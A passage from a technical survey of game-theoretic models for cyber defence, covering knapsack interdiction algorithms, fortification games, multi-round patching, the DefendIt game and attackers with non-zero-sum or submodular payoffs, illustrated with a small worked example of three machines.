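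Chen and colleagues also consider an attacker with more than one limit, such as money and staff time. With two limits, their method gets within a factor of about 2 of the optimum and Weninger's within about 3, but no polynomial-time method can guarantee a loss below 4/3 of the optimum unless P = NP.

### Exact algorithms

Scott DeNegre introduced knapsack interdiction in a 2011 thesis and solved problems with up to 15 items. Most later progress came from better ways to prove that a plan is optimal, because good plans turned out to be easy to find.

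The 2016 algorithm of Caprara and colleagues also starts with an attacker who can buy fractions of exploits. It finds the best patch plan against that attacker, then solves the real attacker's knapsack to see how much the plan loses. Next it adds a constraint that any better plan must block enough of the exploits the attacker just used. It repeats these steps until no better plan is possible. In the tests, the first or second plan was usually optimal. For one problem with 50 items, the algorithm found the best plan on its second try but needed 693 more rounds to prove it, taking about 25 minutes in total. It solved every 50-item problem within an hour but ran out of time on two of the ten with 55 items.

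The hard problems had fairly small budgets. When both budgets were large, the attacker's budget covered every exploit the defender had not blocked. The fractional attacker then had no advantage over the real one, and the algorithm finished in two rounds.

The 2016 algorithm lacked a good lower bound on the defender's loss. *A new exact approach for the Bilevel Knapsack with Interdiction Constraints* (Della Croce and Scatamacchia, 2018) supplied one. If the attacker buys unpatched exploits in order of value per unit of cost, starting with the highest, the critical exploit is the one at which the budget runs out. The algorithm doesn't know in advance which exploit this will be under the best patch plan, so it tries each candidate. For each one, the attacker can get at least the unpatched exploits ranked above it, and an integer program finds the smallest total value these can have, which is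 the lower bound. The algorithm discards any candidate whose bound is no lower than the loss under a plan it has already found. It solved each of the earlier test problems in about a second or less, and new ones with up to 500 items in at most 37 seconds.

In *A fast combinatorial algorithm for the bilevel knapsack problem with interdiction constraints*, Weninger and Fukasawa (2025) get a lower bound on the defender's loss by changing the order of moves. For each vulnerability in turn, the defender decides whether to patch it, then the attacker decides whether to exploit it. The defender now sees earlier exploits before choosing later patches, while the attacker has to commit to those exploits without seeing the later patches. Both changes favour the defender, so the loss in this game can't exceed the loss in the real one.

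Dynamic programming solves the new game. Let $\omega(i,b,c)$ be the loss from vulnerability $i$ onwards when the defender has $b$ left to spend and the attacker has $c$. With $d_i$ for the patch cost,

$$\omega(i,b,c)=\min\bigl\{\,\omega(i+1,\,b-d_i,\,c),\ \max\{\mu_i+\omega(i+1,\,b,\,c-a_i),\ \omega(i+1,\,b,\,c)\}\bigr\},$$

leaving out any option that a side can't afford. In the running example, the list starts with A, which has the highest value per unit of exploit cost. If the defender patches A, it has nothing left and the attacker takes B and C for 11. If it doesn't, the attacker can exploit A for 10, after which it can't afford anything else. If the attacker passes on A, the defender patches B and C and the attacker gets nothing. The lower bound is therefore 10, which is the true value. The order of the list matters, since going through it backwards gives a bound of only 6.

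The full algorithm builds a patch plan one vulnerability at a time and abandons any partial plan whose lower bound is no better than the best complete plan so far. According to Weninger and Fukasawa's 2023 slides, the turn-taking game had the same value as the real game in 85% of the test problems. The algorithm was faster than Della Croce and Scatamacchia's on 99% of the problems in the literature, and it solved 53 of the 72 previously unsolved ones. In one group of 50 problems, where value and exploit cost were closely linked, it solved all 50 in about half a second each, while Della Croce and Scatamacchia's solved 41 and took 690 seconds on average, counting an hour for each failure.

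The exception is lists where each exploit's cost equals its value. Every exploit then offers the same return, so ranking them by value per unit of cost doesn't help predict which ones the attacker will choose. In Weninger's 2026 tests, the exact algorithm failed to finish within an hour on 16 of 100 such problems. The approximation took at most 7 milliseconds and came within 0.3% of the optimum, or of the best known lower bound where the optimum is unknown. Real lists might come close to this case if sellers price exploits according to the damage each can do.

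### Protect, attack, adjust

A defender can often act again after an attack, for example by moving work to machines that survived. Fortification games include this response as a third stage. The defender first protects some assets, the attacker then disables some of the others, and the defender makes the best use of what remains.

Suppose A, B and C are three machines with one vulnerability each, and the defender has enough staff to run any two of them. A running machine earns its value. The patch costs, exploit costs and budgets are the usual ones. Without an attack, the defender would run A and B and earn 16. If it patches B and C, the attacker disables A, and the defender runs B and C for 11. If it patches A, the attacker disables B and C, and the defender runs only A, for 10. So patching B and C is better, and the attack reduces the defender's earnings by 5. Losing A would reduce them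 by 10 if C could not replace it.

If the defender had enough staff for all three machines, it would have no choice to make in the last stage and would run every machine that survived. The game would then be knapsack interdiction again, with the defender keeping 21 minus the attacker's gain.

*An Exact Method for Fortification Games* (Leitner, Ljubić and colleagues, 2021) solves such games by collecting attacks one at a time. Each attack puts a ceiling on what the defender can earn, equal to the amount left after that attack plus the value of any attacked machines the defender had patched. With $y_i=1$ for a patched machine, the attack on A gives a ceiling of $11+10y_A$, and the attack on B and C gives $10+6y_B+5y_C$. The algorithm picks the patches that make the lowest ceiling as high as possible, then searches for an attack that would leave the defender with less than that ceiling. If it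 finds one, it adds a new ceiling. In the example, these two ceilings are enough. A defender who patches A has too little budget left for B or C and earns at most 10, while one who doesn't patch A earns at most 11.

Every search for a worse attack is itself an interdiction problem, so the difficulty depends heavily on the defender's final task. When that task was to find the shortest path through a network, Leitner and colleagues solved games on networks with up to 330,386 nodes. When it is a knapsack problem, the question is whether some set of patches leaves a good enough response to every attack, which puts the game on the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues prove that the game is complete for that level even if all patches cost the same and all attacks cost the same, and that further rounds of protection and attack move it to higher levels.

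They prove the same third-level result for a game that resembles the spread of malware. The defender vaccinates some nodes of a network, the attacker infects others, and the defender then quarantines some of the remaining nodes before the infection reaches them. This game includes the links between machines that Dueling Knapsack leaves out, and it is just as hard when every node has the same value and every action costs 1.

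## Planning over repeated rounds

Dueling Knapsack ends after one round, but a real network keeps running. Patches stay in place, so the defender has fewer left to apply. The attacker keeps the machines it has captured and can use them to reach others. It can also reuse its exploits. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the attacker spends budget on an exploit once and benefits from it in every later period until the defender has repaired the affected machines. The best plan for one round may therefore leave a player worse placed for the next.

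### When one machine falls

In the multi-round part of their 2022 paper, Goohs and colleagues treat a network as machines joined by links. A side can attack only the machines that border its own, so the defender needs patches only along the border, which moves whenever control of a machine changes.

In the example, the orange player holds machine M1 and the blue player holds M2 to M5. (The text mentions seven machines, but the tables list five.) M2 has vulnerabilities V2 and V3; M3 has V1, V2 and V5; M4 has V2, V3 and V4; and M5 has V1 and V4.

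| Position | Blue's border machines | Patches for blue to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M2 | V2, V3 |
| Orange has taken M2 | M3, M4 | V1, V2 (on both), V3, V4, V5 |
| Orange has then taken M3 | M4, M5 | V1, V2, V3, V4 (on both) |
| Orange has taken M4 instead | M3, M5 | V1 (on both), V2, V4, V5 |

Losing M2 increases blue's possible patches from two to six. Blue's next problem depends on where orange attacks. V5 drops off blue's list if M3 falls, and V3 does if M4 falls. When V3 and V5 are much more dangerous than the rest, blue can't tell in advance which of them will matter, and any hours spent preparing the wrong patch are wasted.

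Earlier patches can also hurt the defender. Goohs and colleagues assume that a patch stays on a machine when the machine changes hands. Suppose blue had the budget for only one patch on M2, chose V3, and lost the machine through V2. Because V3 is still patched, blue can retake M2 only through V2, which orange can close with one patch. If blue had patched nothing, orange would have needed two.

Goohs and colleagues define a multi-round objective for the defender but leave solving it to future work. The objective adds up the hazard removed in each time step, with later steps discounted. It would count blue's patch on M2 as a gain and never subtract that gain when M2 was compromised, so it isn't a reliable measure of the defender's loss.

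To see how much the patching problem varies with the border, they generated a network of 8 machines and 200 vulnerabilities and treated each of the 255 possible groups of machines as a border. For each group they listed the total hazard of every vulnerability, then compared the lists in pairs. Many pairs were quite dissimilar, though not completely unrelated. Some similarity is inevitable, since two randomly chosen groups share two machines on average. The test compares hazards, not losses, so it doesn't show how much a defender would lose by keeping an old plan after the border moved.

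The variety of software on a network affects how abrupt these changes are. If all machines run the same software, the defender can keep nearly the same patch plan as it loses machines, but the attacker may capture the whole network with one exploit. With varied software, the attacker needs more exploits, and the defender's best plan changes more with each loss.

### Two rounds of the running example

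Suppose the game with A, B and C lasts two rounds, with the usual budgets in each. Each vulnerability is on its own machine, and the attacker gains a machine's value only once, on capturing it. If the game reset completely after the first round, the expected loss over both rounds would be twice 5.24, or 10.48.

If patches last into round 2, the total over both rounds is only 5.24. The defender patches either {A} or {B,C} in round 1 and has the budget for the other set in round 2, so nothing is left to exploit. Solving round 1 on its own still gives the best mix for that round, but doubling its value overstates the total.

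Now suppose that administrators manage A from C. An attacker who captures C in round 1 can take A in round 2 at no cost, even if A is patched. The table gives the total loss over both rounds.

| | Patch {A} first | Patch {B,C} first |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploit {A} first** | 0 | 10 |
| **Exploit {B,C} first** | 21 | 0 |

The loss of 21 consists of 11 for B and C in the first round and 10 for A in the second. The defender should now patch A first with probability 10/31, or about 0.32, which limits the expected loss to 210/31, or about 6.77. If the defender keeps the one-round probability of 10/21, the expected loss can reach 10, almost 50% more.

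This version can still be reduced to a one-round game by raising C's value from 5 to 15. But that shortcut fails if the attack budget is 5, because the attacker can exploit A and C together in round 1, and the higher value for C would count A twice. The general method works backwards from the last round. For every possible outcome of a round, the planner adds the value of the game that continues from the resulting position to that round's payoff. With 50 vulnerabilities, the patches alone allow about a quadrillion positions, so the method is practical only for small or simplified networks.

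Separate planning is good enough when the defender's future loss depends little on what happens in the current round. Suppose the expected future loss after this round is at least $L$ and at most $H$, whatever happens now. If the defender uses the one-round mix now and plans properly afterwards, the total loss is at most the one-round value plus $H$. The attacker can guarantee a total loss of at least the one-round value plus $L$. Separate planning therefore adds at most $H-L$ to the defender's loss. In the example with the route from C to A, the future loss is either 0 or 10, so the bound is 10, while the actual extra loss is 3.23.

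Solving each round separately is a fair approximation when every likely outcome leaves the defender in a similar position. This could happen in a network where no machine gives access to others, or when the vulnerability list changes so quickly that this month's patches hardly affect next month's problem. The approximation is poor when a few machines control access to many others, as C does here.

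Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gives conditions under which a one-round solution is exactly right for the whole series. One condition is that each round's payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on the current position and a part that depends only on the current actions. Lasting patches break this condition, because an exploit's payoff depends on whether an earlier patch blocks it. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so planning each round separately can still work, as it did before C opened a route to A. A later correction, *A Note on "Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games"*, shows by example that Sobel's assumptions have to be somewhat stronger.

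### Not knowing who holds what

In the full model that Goohs and colleagues published in 2024, no player has complete information about who controls which machines. A player can find out whether it still holds a machine only by trying to patch it, and another player's hidden move can immediately make that knowledge outdated.

(The printed rule for changes of control needs a correction before anyone programs it. It combines the vulnerability's status, the patch and the exploit by exclusive-or, so a machine with an unpatched vulnerability would change hands even if nobody attacked it. Control should pass only if someone exploits a vulnerability that is unpatched.)

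Repeated rounds also make it harder to keep patches secret. In the running example, an attacker can work out the whole patch plan from one failed exploit against B. The defender can't usefully re-randomize patches that are already in place, so the attacker can plan around them from then on, as in knapsack interdiction.

A defender who doesn't know where the attacker is can prepare for every possible location. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) studies an attacker who is already inside the network. The model places a copy of the attacker at every location where it might be, lets each copy advance separately, and has the defender choose a limited number of machines to protect. The defender doesn't have to guess the location, but may spend part of its budget on routes that nobody is using. Khakpour and Parker convert a game in which the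 defender can't see some of the attacker's actions into one in which both sides see everything. They prove that this conversion is sound for some classes of security games, not all.

Defenders can learn from repeated attacks too. In the 2022 paper, Goohs and colleagues adjust public hazard scores toward the frequency with which an attacker has used each vulnerability. They tested this on a simulated attacker who used 58 of 200 vulnerabilities. The estimate's cosine similarity to the attacker's true preferences, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.8 after 50 observed attacks and 0.9 after about 75. But this attacker never changed its habits, and Goohs and colleagues acknowledge that one who knew about the method could use feints to hide its preferences.

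### DefendIt

*Analysis of a Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm And DefendIt* (Lehre, Hevia Fajardo and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of learning by giving the players no feedback. Its game, DefendIt, extends FlipIt to several resources and gives each side a budget for the whole game. Both sides decide in advance when to move on each resource. With 10 resources and 40 time steps, a strategy is a list of 400 yes-or-no choices.

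The defender starts with every resource. If only one side moves on a resource, that side gets it. If both move or neither does, the owner stays the same. (One sentence in the paper gives ties to the defender, but the formula doesn't.) Holding resource $j$ pays $v_j$ per step. Each move on it costs $c_j$, which counts against the budget but doesn't reduce the payoff. If the defender holds resource $j$ for $T_j$ of the 40 steps, the payoffs are

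$$\text{defender: } \sum_j v_j T_j, \qquad \text{attacker: } \sum_j v_j\,(40-T_j).$$

A player who exceeds its budget gets minus the number of moves it made instead.

While both sides stay within budget, their payoffs add up to the constant $40\sum_j v_j$. Subtracting half of that constant from each payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing either side's best strategy. The penalty for overspending means the total is no longer constant. For example, with one resource worth 5 and a game of two steps, the players normally share 10, but if the defender overspends by moving twice and the attacker never moves, the defender gets −2 and the attacker gets 0.

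The game is therefore not zero-sum when a player overspends, but this doesn't affect its equilibria. Overspending always yields less than 0, while never moving yields at least 0, so overspending is strictly dominated. The equilibria are the same as if both sides had to stay within budget. The penalty affects only search algorithms that try over-budget strategies.

Lehre and colleagues prove that deciding whether a player can reach a given payoff against a fixed opponent is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a computer can quickly play out a proposed strategy and add up the payoff. It is hard because it includes the knapsack problem as a special case. In a one-step game where the attacker moves on every resource, the defender keeps exactly the resources on which it also moves, so it has to find the most valuable set that fits its budget. When each resource's cost equals its value, as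 in the experiments, the defender in this game has to spend as much of its budget as possible. This version of the problem, called subset sum, is also NP-complete.

Lehre and colleagues conclude that measuring how far their strategies are from the optimum is intractable, which seems too pessimistic for games of this size. Against a fixed opponent, a planner can find the best way to use each number of moves from 0 to 40 on each resource separately, then use a knapsack table to choose how many moves to make on each. With costs in whole units and a budget of 28,000, filling the table takes about 11 million steps, which a laptop can do quickly.

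They search for strategies with an evolutionary algorithm, the pairwise dominance coevolutionary algorithm (PDCoEA). It works as follows:

1. Start with a population of random defender strategies and an equally large population of random attacker strategies.
2. Draw two pairs at random, each with one defender and one attacker.
3. Select the first pair if neither of its members would do worse against its partner than the corresponding member of the second pair would. Otherwise select the second pair.
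4. Copy the selected pair into the next generation, changing each yes-or-no choice with a small probability.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the next generation is full, then start again from it.

A pair is a pure equilibrium if it passes the test in step 3 against every possible rival. A game like the running example has no such pair for the populations to settle on. In the experiments, payoffs levelled off but kept fluctuating, and the strategies didn't converge.

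**Population size.** With both budgets at 28,000, Lehre and colleagues compared populations of 500 with a simpler algorithm that evolves a single pair. The single pair did better for the first 20,000 evaluations, but the populations were significantly better from 50,000 on. Among populations of 1 to 100, adding two strategies usually raised the payoffs at a given point in the search. Once payoffs had stabilized, population size made no significant difference, so larger populations seem to speed up the search without improving the final result.

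The experiments used budgets of 280, 2,800 and 28,000. The average move costs 200, so the smallest budget buys about one move, while moving on everything at every step would cost about 80,000. Larger budgets let the populations find affordable strategies and reach a stalemate sooner. When the attacker had only 280, raising the defender's budget made both sides reach the stalemate sooner. These results are mainly about how fast the algorithm works, and don't measure how much an extra unit of budget is worth to a defender.

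The mutation rate is the average number of choices that change in each copy. When both sides had budgets of 280, most strategies stayed within budget only at rates up to 0.44. That limit rose to 0.68 for a defender with 2,800, and a defender with 28,000 could use even the highest rate tested, 1.0. The opponent's budget also mattered, since an attacker with 280 could use rates up to 0.62 against a defender with 28,000. A strategy that fits a tiny budget contains almost no moves, so nearly every random change adds one and may exceed the budget. An earlier theoretical result puts the algorithm's general limit at about 0.69, the rate at which half of the copies contain no change.

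Because every resource's cost equals its value, the experiments can't show how either side would treat a valuable machine that costs little to defend. Patches also don't last in the game, since a defender's move doesn't stop the attacker from taking the resource one step later.

### Stealthy attacks under strict budgets

Zhang and colleagues obtain more exact results for a similar game in continuous time. The attacker sees every defensive move, while the defender sees nothing. A defensive move restores a machine immediately, as when an administrator replaces a stolen key, but an attack takes time to succeed. The defender's budget limits its moves per unit of time, and the attacker's budget limits the average number of attacks in progress. Each side's payoff also includes a deduction for its own moves, so the game isn't zero-sum.

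Their main result is that two simple strategies are best replies to each other, even when the attacker may adapt to what it sees. The defender restores each machine at regular intervals. After each restoration, the attacker attacks at once with a fixed probability for that machine, and otherwise waits for the next restoration.

The defender does best to restore each machine at regular intervals, because lengthening one interval gives the attacker at least as much time as shortening another by the same amount takes away. The attacker has no reason to wait after a restoration, since a later attack leaves less time in control. If its budget is too small to attack after every restoration, it can choose at random which attacks to skip, because equal intervals give every attack on the same machine the same return. Dividing its budget among machines is then a fractional knapsack problem. Attacking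 with a fixed probability may no longer be best if the defender varies the intervals in a pattern, because the attacker can use the last interval to predict the next.

Zhang and colleagues prove that when attack times are fixed, these strategies have at least one equilibrium in which neither side randomizes over its defence frequencies or attack probabilities. There can be several such equilibria, and their payoffs can differ, unlike in a zero-sum game. In their example with two machines, the defender loses about 1.02 per unit of time in one equilibrium and between 1.13 and 1.17 in others.

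Unlike in Dueling Knapsack, the defender can also gain by announcing its strategy, because firmly committing to restore a machine frequently can make attacking it unprofitable. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal schedule to announce. In a test with five machines of different values, the defender protected all of them when the attack budget was small, but left the least valuable ones unprotected when it was large. In the divisible game, by contrast, a larger attack budget does not change the patch probabilities as long as the one-line formula applies.

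Goohs and colleagues object that the model includes only one type of attack and assumes the attacker has complete information about the defender's network. Its defensive moves are also temporary, so a regular schedule makes sense for recurring work such as replacing keys, but the model doesn't show which lasting patches a defender should install first.

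## Checking whether the game is zero-sum and additive

Two of the six assumptions behind Dueling Knapsack affect its answers most. One is that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The other is that the damage from a set of exploits is the sum of the damage from each exploit.

### Attackers who can keep their money

The zero-sum assumption is sound if unspent attack budget is worthless and both sides put the same value on every target. A team of salaried hackers whose hours would otherwise go to waste comes close to meeting the first condition, but a criminal who buys exploits doesn't, because the criminal can keep any unspent money.

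Suppose each unspent unit of attack budget is worth $c$ to the attacker in the running example. If the defender patches {A} with probability $d$ and {B,C} otherwise, exploiting A nets $10(1-d)-3c$ and exploiting B and C nets $11d-4c$. The two are equal at $d=(10+c)/21$. At $c=1$ this is 11/21, up from 10/21 in the original game. The defender has to patch A more often because exploiting A leaves one more unit unspent than exploiting B and C, which makes A relatively more attractive.

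The attacker's probabilities only have to make the two patch plans equally good for the defender, and that depends only on damage. The probabilities therefore stay at 11/21 and 10/21, and the expected loss stays at 110/21.

| Worth of an unspent unit | Exploit plans in use | Chance of patching {A} | Expected loss | Attacker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {A}, {B,C} | 0.476 | 5.24 | 5.24 |
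| 1 | {A}, {B,C} | 0.524 | 5.24 | 1.76 |
| 1.4 | {A}, {B} | 0.538 | 3.75 | 0.43 |
| 1.6 | none | 0.520 to 0.533 | 0 | 0 |

Above $c=50/37$, or about 1.35, exploiting C no longer covers its cost, so the attacker drops it and the loss falls to 3.75. From $c=30/19$, or about 1.58, the defender can make every attack unprofitable. This requires $10(1-d)\le 3c$ and $6d\le 2c$, and some $d$ meets both conditions once $c$ reaches 30/19. (At exactly that price the attacker breaks even and might still attack.)

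The game is no longer zero-sum, but a planner can still solve it as if it were. The defender's loss and the attacker's net gain differ by $c$ times the attacker's spending, and the defender's patches don't change that amount for a given exploit plan. A defender who minimises the attacker's net gain therefore ranks patch plans in the same order as one who minimises the loss. The same reasoning covers a defender who pays $\hat c$ for each unit of patching. With $a_i$ and $d_i$ for the exploit and patch costs, both sides behave as they would in a zero-sum game with the payoff

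$$\sum_i \mu_i x_i(1-y_i)\;-\;c\sum_i a_i x_i\;+\;\hat c\sum_i d_i y_i .$$

The linear program and the double oracle method work as before. Each side's best reply still solves a knapsack problem, with item values $\mu_i(1-p_i)-c\,a_i$ for the attacker and $\mu_i q_i-\hat c\,d_i$ for the defender, and leaves out any item whose value is negative. The planner has to compute the defender's loss separately, because it is not the value of this game.

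In the running example, charging for patches leaves the two mixes unchanged until $\hat c$ reaches about 2.38, because both useful patch plans cost 2. At that point, patching C is no longer worth its cost.

### Deterrence by cost

To deter an attacker, the defender has to patch each vulnerability with probability at least $1-c\,a_i/\mu_i$. The size of the attack budget doesn't matter, because if each exploit loses money, so does any set of them. The bound is the patch formula from the divisible game with $c$ in place of $\alpha$, the amount that one more unit of budget earns the attacker. An attacker who gets more than $\alpha$ from keeping a unit of budget won't spend it. In the divisible version of the example, deterrence starts at $c=1.5$.

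Cheaper exploits make deterrence harder. At $c=2$, the defender can deter every attack in the example. Making all exploits 25% cheaper changes profits as much as lowering $c$ to 1.5 would, and then no patch plan deters the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that attackers who replace human labour with AI could launch far more attacks.

*A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (Park and Dagher, 2025) includes both sides' costs in a game about honeypots, decoys that catch attackers. An attack on a node worth $V$ costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $P$, unless the defender has placed a honeypot in its way, in which case it always fails. The attacker goes ahead only if $VP\ge C$. This condition is too weak as a test of deterrence, because it assumes that no honeypot is in the way. In the running example, exploiting an unpatched A is profitable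 until $c$ exceeds 3.33, but random patching deters the attacker once $c$ exceeds a threshold less than half as large.

For any pair of choices, the two payoffs in their game differ from a zero-sum pair only by amounts that each side controls alone, so the conversion above works here too. Park and Dagher also report that adding nodes dilutes the attacker's efforts and raises the defender's payoff. Part of that rise follows from the definition of the defender's payoff, which includes the total value of the nodes.

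Xu and Lui charge both sides for the resources they use. For example, a single target might be worth 10, with an attack costing 3, protection costing 2, and protection stopping 90% of the damage. In their linear model, if both sides have budget to spare, the attacker attacks with probability 0.22 and the defender protects with probability 0.78. The attacker then breaks even on average, and a bigger budget would not help either side.

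Xu and Lui also find that a bigger budget can make the attacker worse off when the attacker is short of resources and the defender is not. The extra attacks make extra protection worthwhile for the defender, which can reduce the attacker's payoff by more than the attacks add. In a zero-sum game, extra budget never lowers the payoff the attacker can guarantee.

### Investment in AI

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker and a defender who each decide how much to invest in AI. The chance of a breach is

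$$q=\frac{q_0\,h(a)}{q_0\,h(a)+(1-q_0)\bigl(1+\delta(a)\,d\,s\bigr)},$$

where $a$ and $d$ are the two investments, $q_0$ is the breach chance without any AI, and $s$ measures how well the defender can process warning signals. The attacker's AI works in two ways. It makes attacks more powerful, through $h$, and it makes the defender's AI less effective, through $\delta$.

If $q_0$ is 20% and the defender's AI contributes $\delta d s=4$, the breach chance is 4.8%. It rises to 9.1% if the attacker's AI doubles the power of attacks, and to 14.3% if it also halves the effectiveness of the defender's AI. Undermining the defender's AI gains the attacker nothing if the defender hasn't invested in it, so defensive spending can at first encourage the attacker to invest more. As defensive spending grows further, the attacker's best investment falls again, and it drops to zero where the defender's AI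 is hard to undermine.

But "zero" here means that the attacker stops investing in AI, not that it stops attacking. In the illustration, the breach chance is still 4.8% when $a=0$. Similarly, Bono says that a defender who can link warning signs across systems may push attackers with very high stakes, such as states, from complex attacks to simpler ones without making them give up.

Bono also lets the two sides have different stakes in a breach. With only one target, the game is still equivalent to a zero-sum one, because dividing each side's payoff by its own stake removes this difference without changing either side's choices.

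### Attackers with different targets in mind

Unequal stakes matter more when there are several targets. Suppose A holds research data that the defender values at 10 but the attacker could sell for only 4, while both sides still value B at 6 and C at 5. In equilibrium, the defender patches {A} with probability 4/15, which makes the attacker indifferent between its two plans. The attacker still exploits A with probability 11/21, and the defender's expected loss is still 5.24.

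So the defender gains nothing from knowing the attacker's values, at least while both sides choose simultaneously. Acting on them is also risky, because if the attacker actually values A at 10, it exploits A every time and the defender's expected loss is 7.33.

A defender does better if it can announce its patching probabilities and credibly commit to them. If it commits to patching {A} with probability slightly above 4/15, an attacker with the lower value for A prefers B and C, and the loss is only about 2.93. When the two sides' values are not proportional, the game cannot be converted to a zero-sum game, so a planner needs the slower general-sum methods.

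### Attacks that move elsewhere

Unspent budget may be valuable to the attacker, who can use it against another organization. Suppose each unit spent there earns the attacker 1.6 and causes an equal loss. If the defender in the example patches nothing, the attacker exploits A and spends its last unit elsewhere, for a total of 11.6. If the defender uses a mix that deters every attack on its own systems, the attacker spends all four units elsewhere and earns 6.4. The defender saves 10, but the combined loss falls by only 5.2 because the other organization loses 4.8 more.

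Bono argues that this leads organizations to spend too much on protecting themselves, since part of that spending only shifts attacks onto others. They also spend too little on sharing warning signs, because most of the benefit goes to others. Bono presents this as an economic argument that extends the model, not as a result derived from it. It also assumes that the attacker must choose between victims. An attacker who can reuse an exploit at almost no cost may attack both organizations, in which case one organization's patches don't divert the attacker to the other.

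### What the zero-sum mix guarantees

A defender who knows nothing about the attacker's motives can still use the original mix. If the values in the game are the defender's own losses, this mix limits the expected loss to 5.24 against any attacker with a budget of 4, including one who saves money, wants different targets, makes mistakes or acts out of spite. This is because the mix limits the expected loss from every exploit plan within that budget, and motives only affect which plan the attacker picks. Goohs and colleagues call this limit the plan's safety level. They suggest that a plan whose safety level is within 8% of the value of the game may be good enough for the defender to stop searching for a better one.

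The guarantee has conditions:

- It covers the average over the random draw. In a single round the loss can be 10 or 11.
- The attacker must not see which plan the defender drew.
- The attacker's budget and costs must not be more favourable to it than the planner assumed. If the attack budget is really 5, the attacker can exploit A and B together, and the same mix allows an expected loss of 8.10.
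- The defender must have its own losses right, including how they combine.

Relying on the guarantee can also be needlessly cautious. At $c=1.7$ the original mix leaves the attacker a profit of 0.14 from exploiting A, so the attacker does so and the defender loses 5.24. Patching {A} half the time would deter every attack, and would still limit the loss to 5.5 if the estimate of $c$ were wrong. Accepting a worst-case loss 0.26 higher for a good chance of losing nothing seems sensible. A planner can look for similar trades by comparing each candidate mix's loss at the estimated $c$ with its worst-case loss.

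### When one exploit is enough

Additivity is a good assumption when each vulnerability affects different machines and losing one machine doesn't change what another is worth. It fails when several vulnerabilities lead to the same machine.

If B and C are on one machine worth 6, which an attacker can take through either of them, and A is unchanged, exploiting B and C together earns 6 instead of 11 when the defender has patched A. The defender then chooses the probability $d$ of patching A so that $10(1-d) = 6d$, which gives $d=0.625$ and a game value of 3.75. A defender that kept the old probability of 10/21 could lose 5.24 on average, because it would patch B and C too often.

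The product printed in the 2024 paper, corrected earlier, implies that this machine falls only if the attacker exploits both B and C and the defender patches neither. Under that formula, a defender with a patch budget of 3 could patch A and B and lose nothing, since one patch would protect the shared machine. But the attacker would get in through C, and the value of the game stays at 3.75. The extra unit of budget does not reduce this value, although it reduces the value of the additive game by 1.90.

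The printed product does describe something real, namely an exploit chain. Many attacks need one exploit to get a foothold and another to take full control, and patching either one stops them. If a machine falls when the attacker completes any one of several chains, the corrected formula given earlier becomes

$$1-\prod_{\text{chains}}\Bigl(1-\prod_{i\,\in\,\text{chain}}x_i(1-y_i)\Bigr).$$

When any single exploit is enough to compromise a machine, a planner can still get an upper bound on the game's true value from the additive game by listing each vulnerability at the full value of its machine. The bound holds because the additive game may count a compromised machine several times but never misses one. If no machine has more than $k$ vulnerabilities, the bound is at most $k$ times the true value. Listing B and C at 6 each gives a bound of 5.45, compared with the true value of 3.75. With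 up to ten vulnerabilities per machine, as in the networks that Goohs and colleagues simulated, the bound could be too loose to be useful.

The bound also fails if the combined loss is greater than the sum of the individual losses. For example, losing one of two mirrored databases may do little harm, while losing both stops the business.

### Best replies with diminishing returns

If one exploit is enough to compromise a machine, a second exploit for the same machine adds nothing. The attacker's payoff is then submodular, which means that adding an exploit to a set never gains more than adding it to a subset of that set. Finding the attacker's best reply is no longer an ordinary knapsack problem, because an exploit's value depends on which others the attacker has chosen.

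The greedy method is easy to adapt by recalculating, at each step, how much each remaining exploit would add, then taking the one with the largest gain per unit of cost. Against the mix with $d=0.625$, A and B each add 3.75, but A costs 3 and B costs 2, so the attacker takes B. After that, A no longer fits and C adds nothing, so the total is 3.75, the best possible.

Robertson and colleagues study this problem in the exploit-market game, where several exploits may open the same vulnerability. They prove that finding the attacker's best reply is NP-complete even against a single known defence, and that no fast method can guarantee more than $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best payoff unless P = NP. They give two methods for the attacker:

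1. **Two greedy runs.** One run ranks exploits by gain per unit of cost and the other by gain alone. Either can do arbitrarily badly, but the better of the two always secures at least $\tfrac12(1-1/e)$, about 32% of the best payoff. A "lazy" version saves time. Gains can only shrink as the set grows, so an old figure is an upper limit, and the method updates only the exploit at the top of the list.
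2. **Multiplicative updates.** This method puts a rising price on the budget as it fills up. Robertson and colleagues give its guarantee as $(1-\varepsilon)(1-1/e)$, where the user chooses a small $\varepsilon$.

The second guarantee can't hold for every list of exploits. Suppose the budget is 100, one exploit costs 51 and opens 52 vulnerabilities, and two others cost 50 and open 50 each, with no overlap. The method takes the first exploit because it has the best ratio. Neither of the others fits in the remaining budget, so the method ends with 52 vulnerabilities instead of 100. The guarantee holds only when each exploit costs a small fraction of the budget.

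Robertson and colleagues tested both methods on 2015 listings from eight darknet markets, which held 235 hacking tools, 167 of them distinct. The greedy methods consistently matched or beat the multiplicative method, and ran faster. This is unsurprising because, with only one budget, the multiplicative method's rising weight on the budget scales every exploit's cost equally, so both it and the cost-based greedy run choose by gain per unit of cost.

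They also used the attacker's reply to decide which exploit a defender should study first. They removed each exploit from the market in turn, solved the attacker's problem again, and recorded how much the payoff fell. When they divided that drop by the exploit's price, a very cheap tool for hacking ICQ, a chat service, ranked first for Windows servers.

The defender has to expose enough vulnerabilities to keep the required applications running, and another greedy method chooses which ones. It repeatedly exposes the vulnerability that lets the most additional applications run per unit of expected loss. If each application needs only one exposed vulnerability from a list of alternatives, the resulting loss is at most $\ln(n)+1$ times the minimum for $n$ applications, or 5.6 times the minimum for 100 applications. No fast method can do much better in general.

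If the two greedy runs find an attack worth 10, the best attack could be worth almost 32. A planner who needs a guaranteed limit on the loss should therefore use a bound proven by a solver, as in the double oracle method.

The defender has the opposite difficulty. If an attacker exploits both B and C on the shared machine, patching only one of them doesn't help, so a greedy method that evaluates one patch at a time would assign no value to either. The planner has to compare sets of patches that together protect a whole machine.

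### The Critical Node Game

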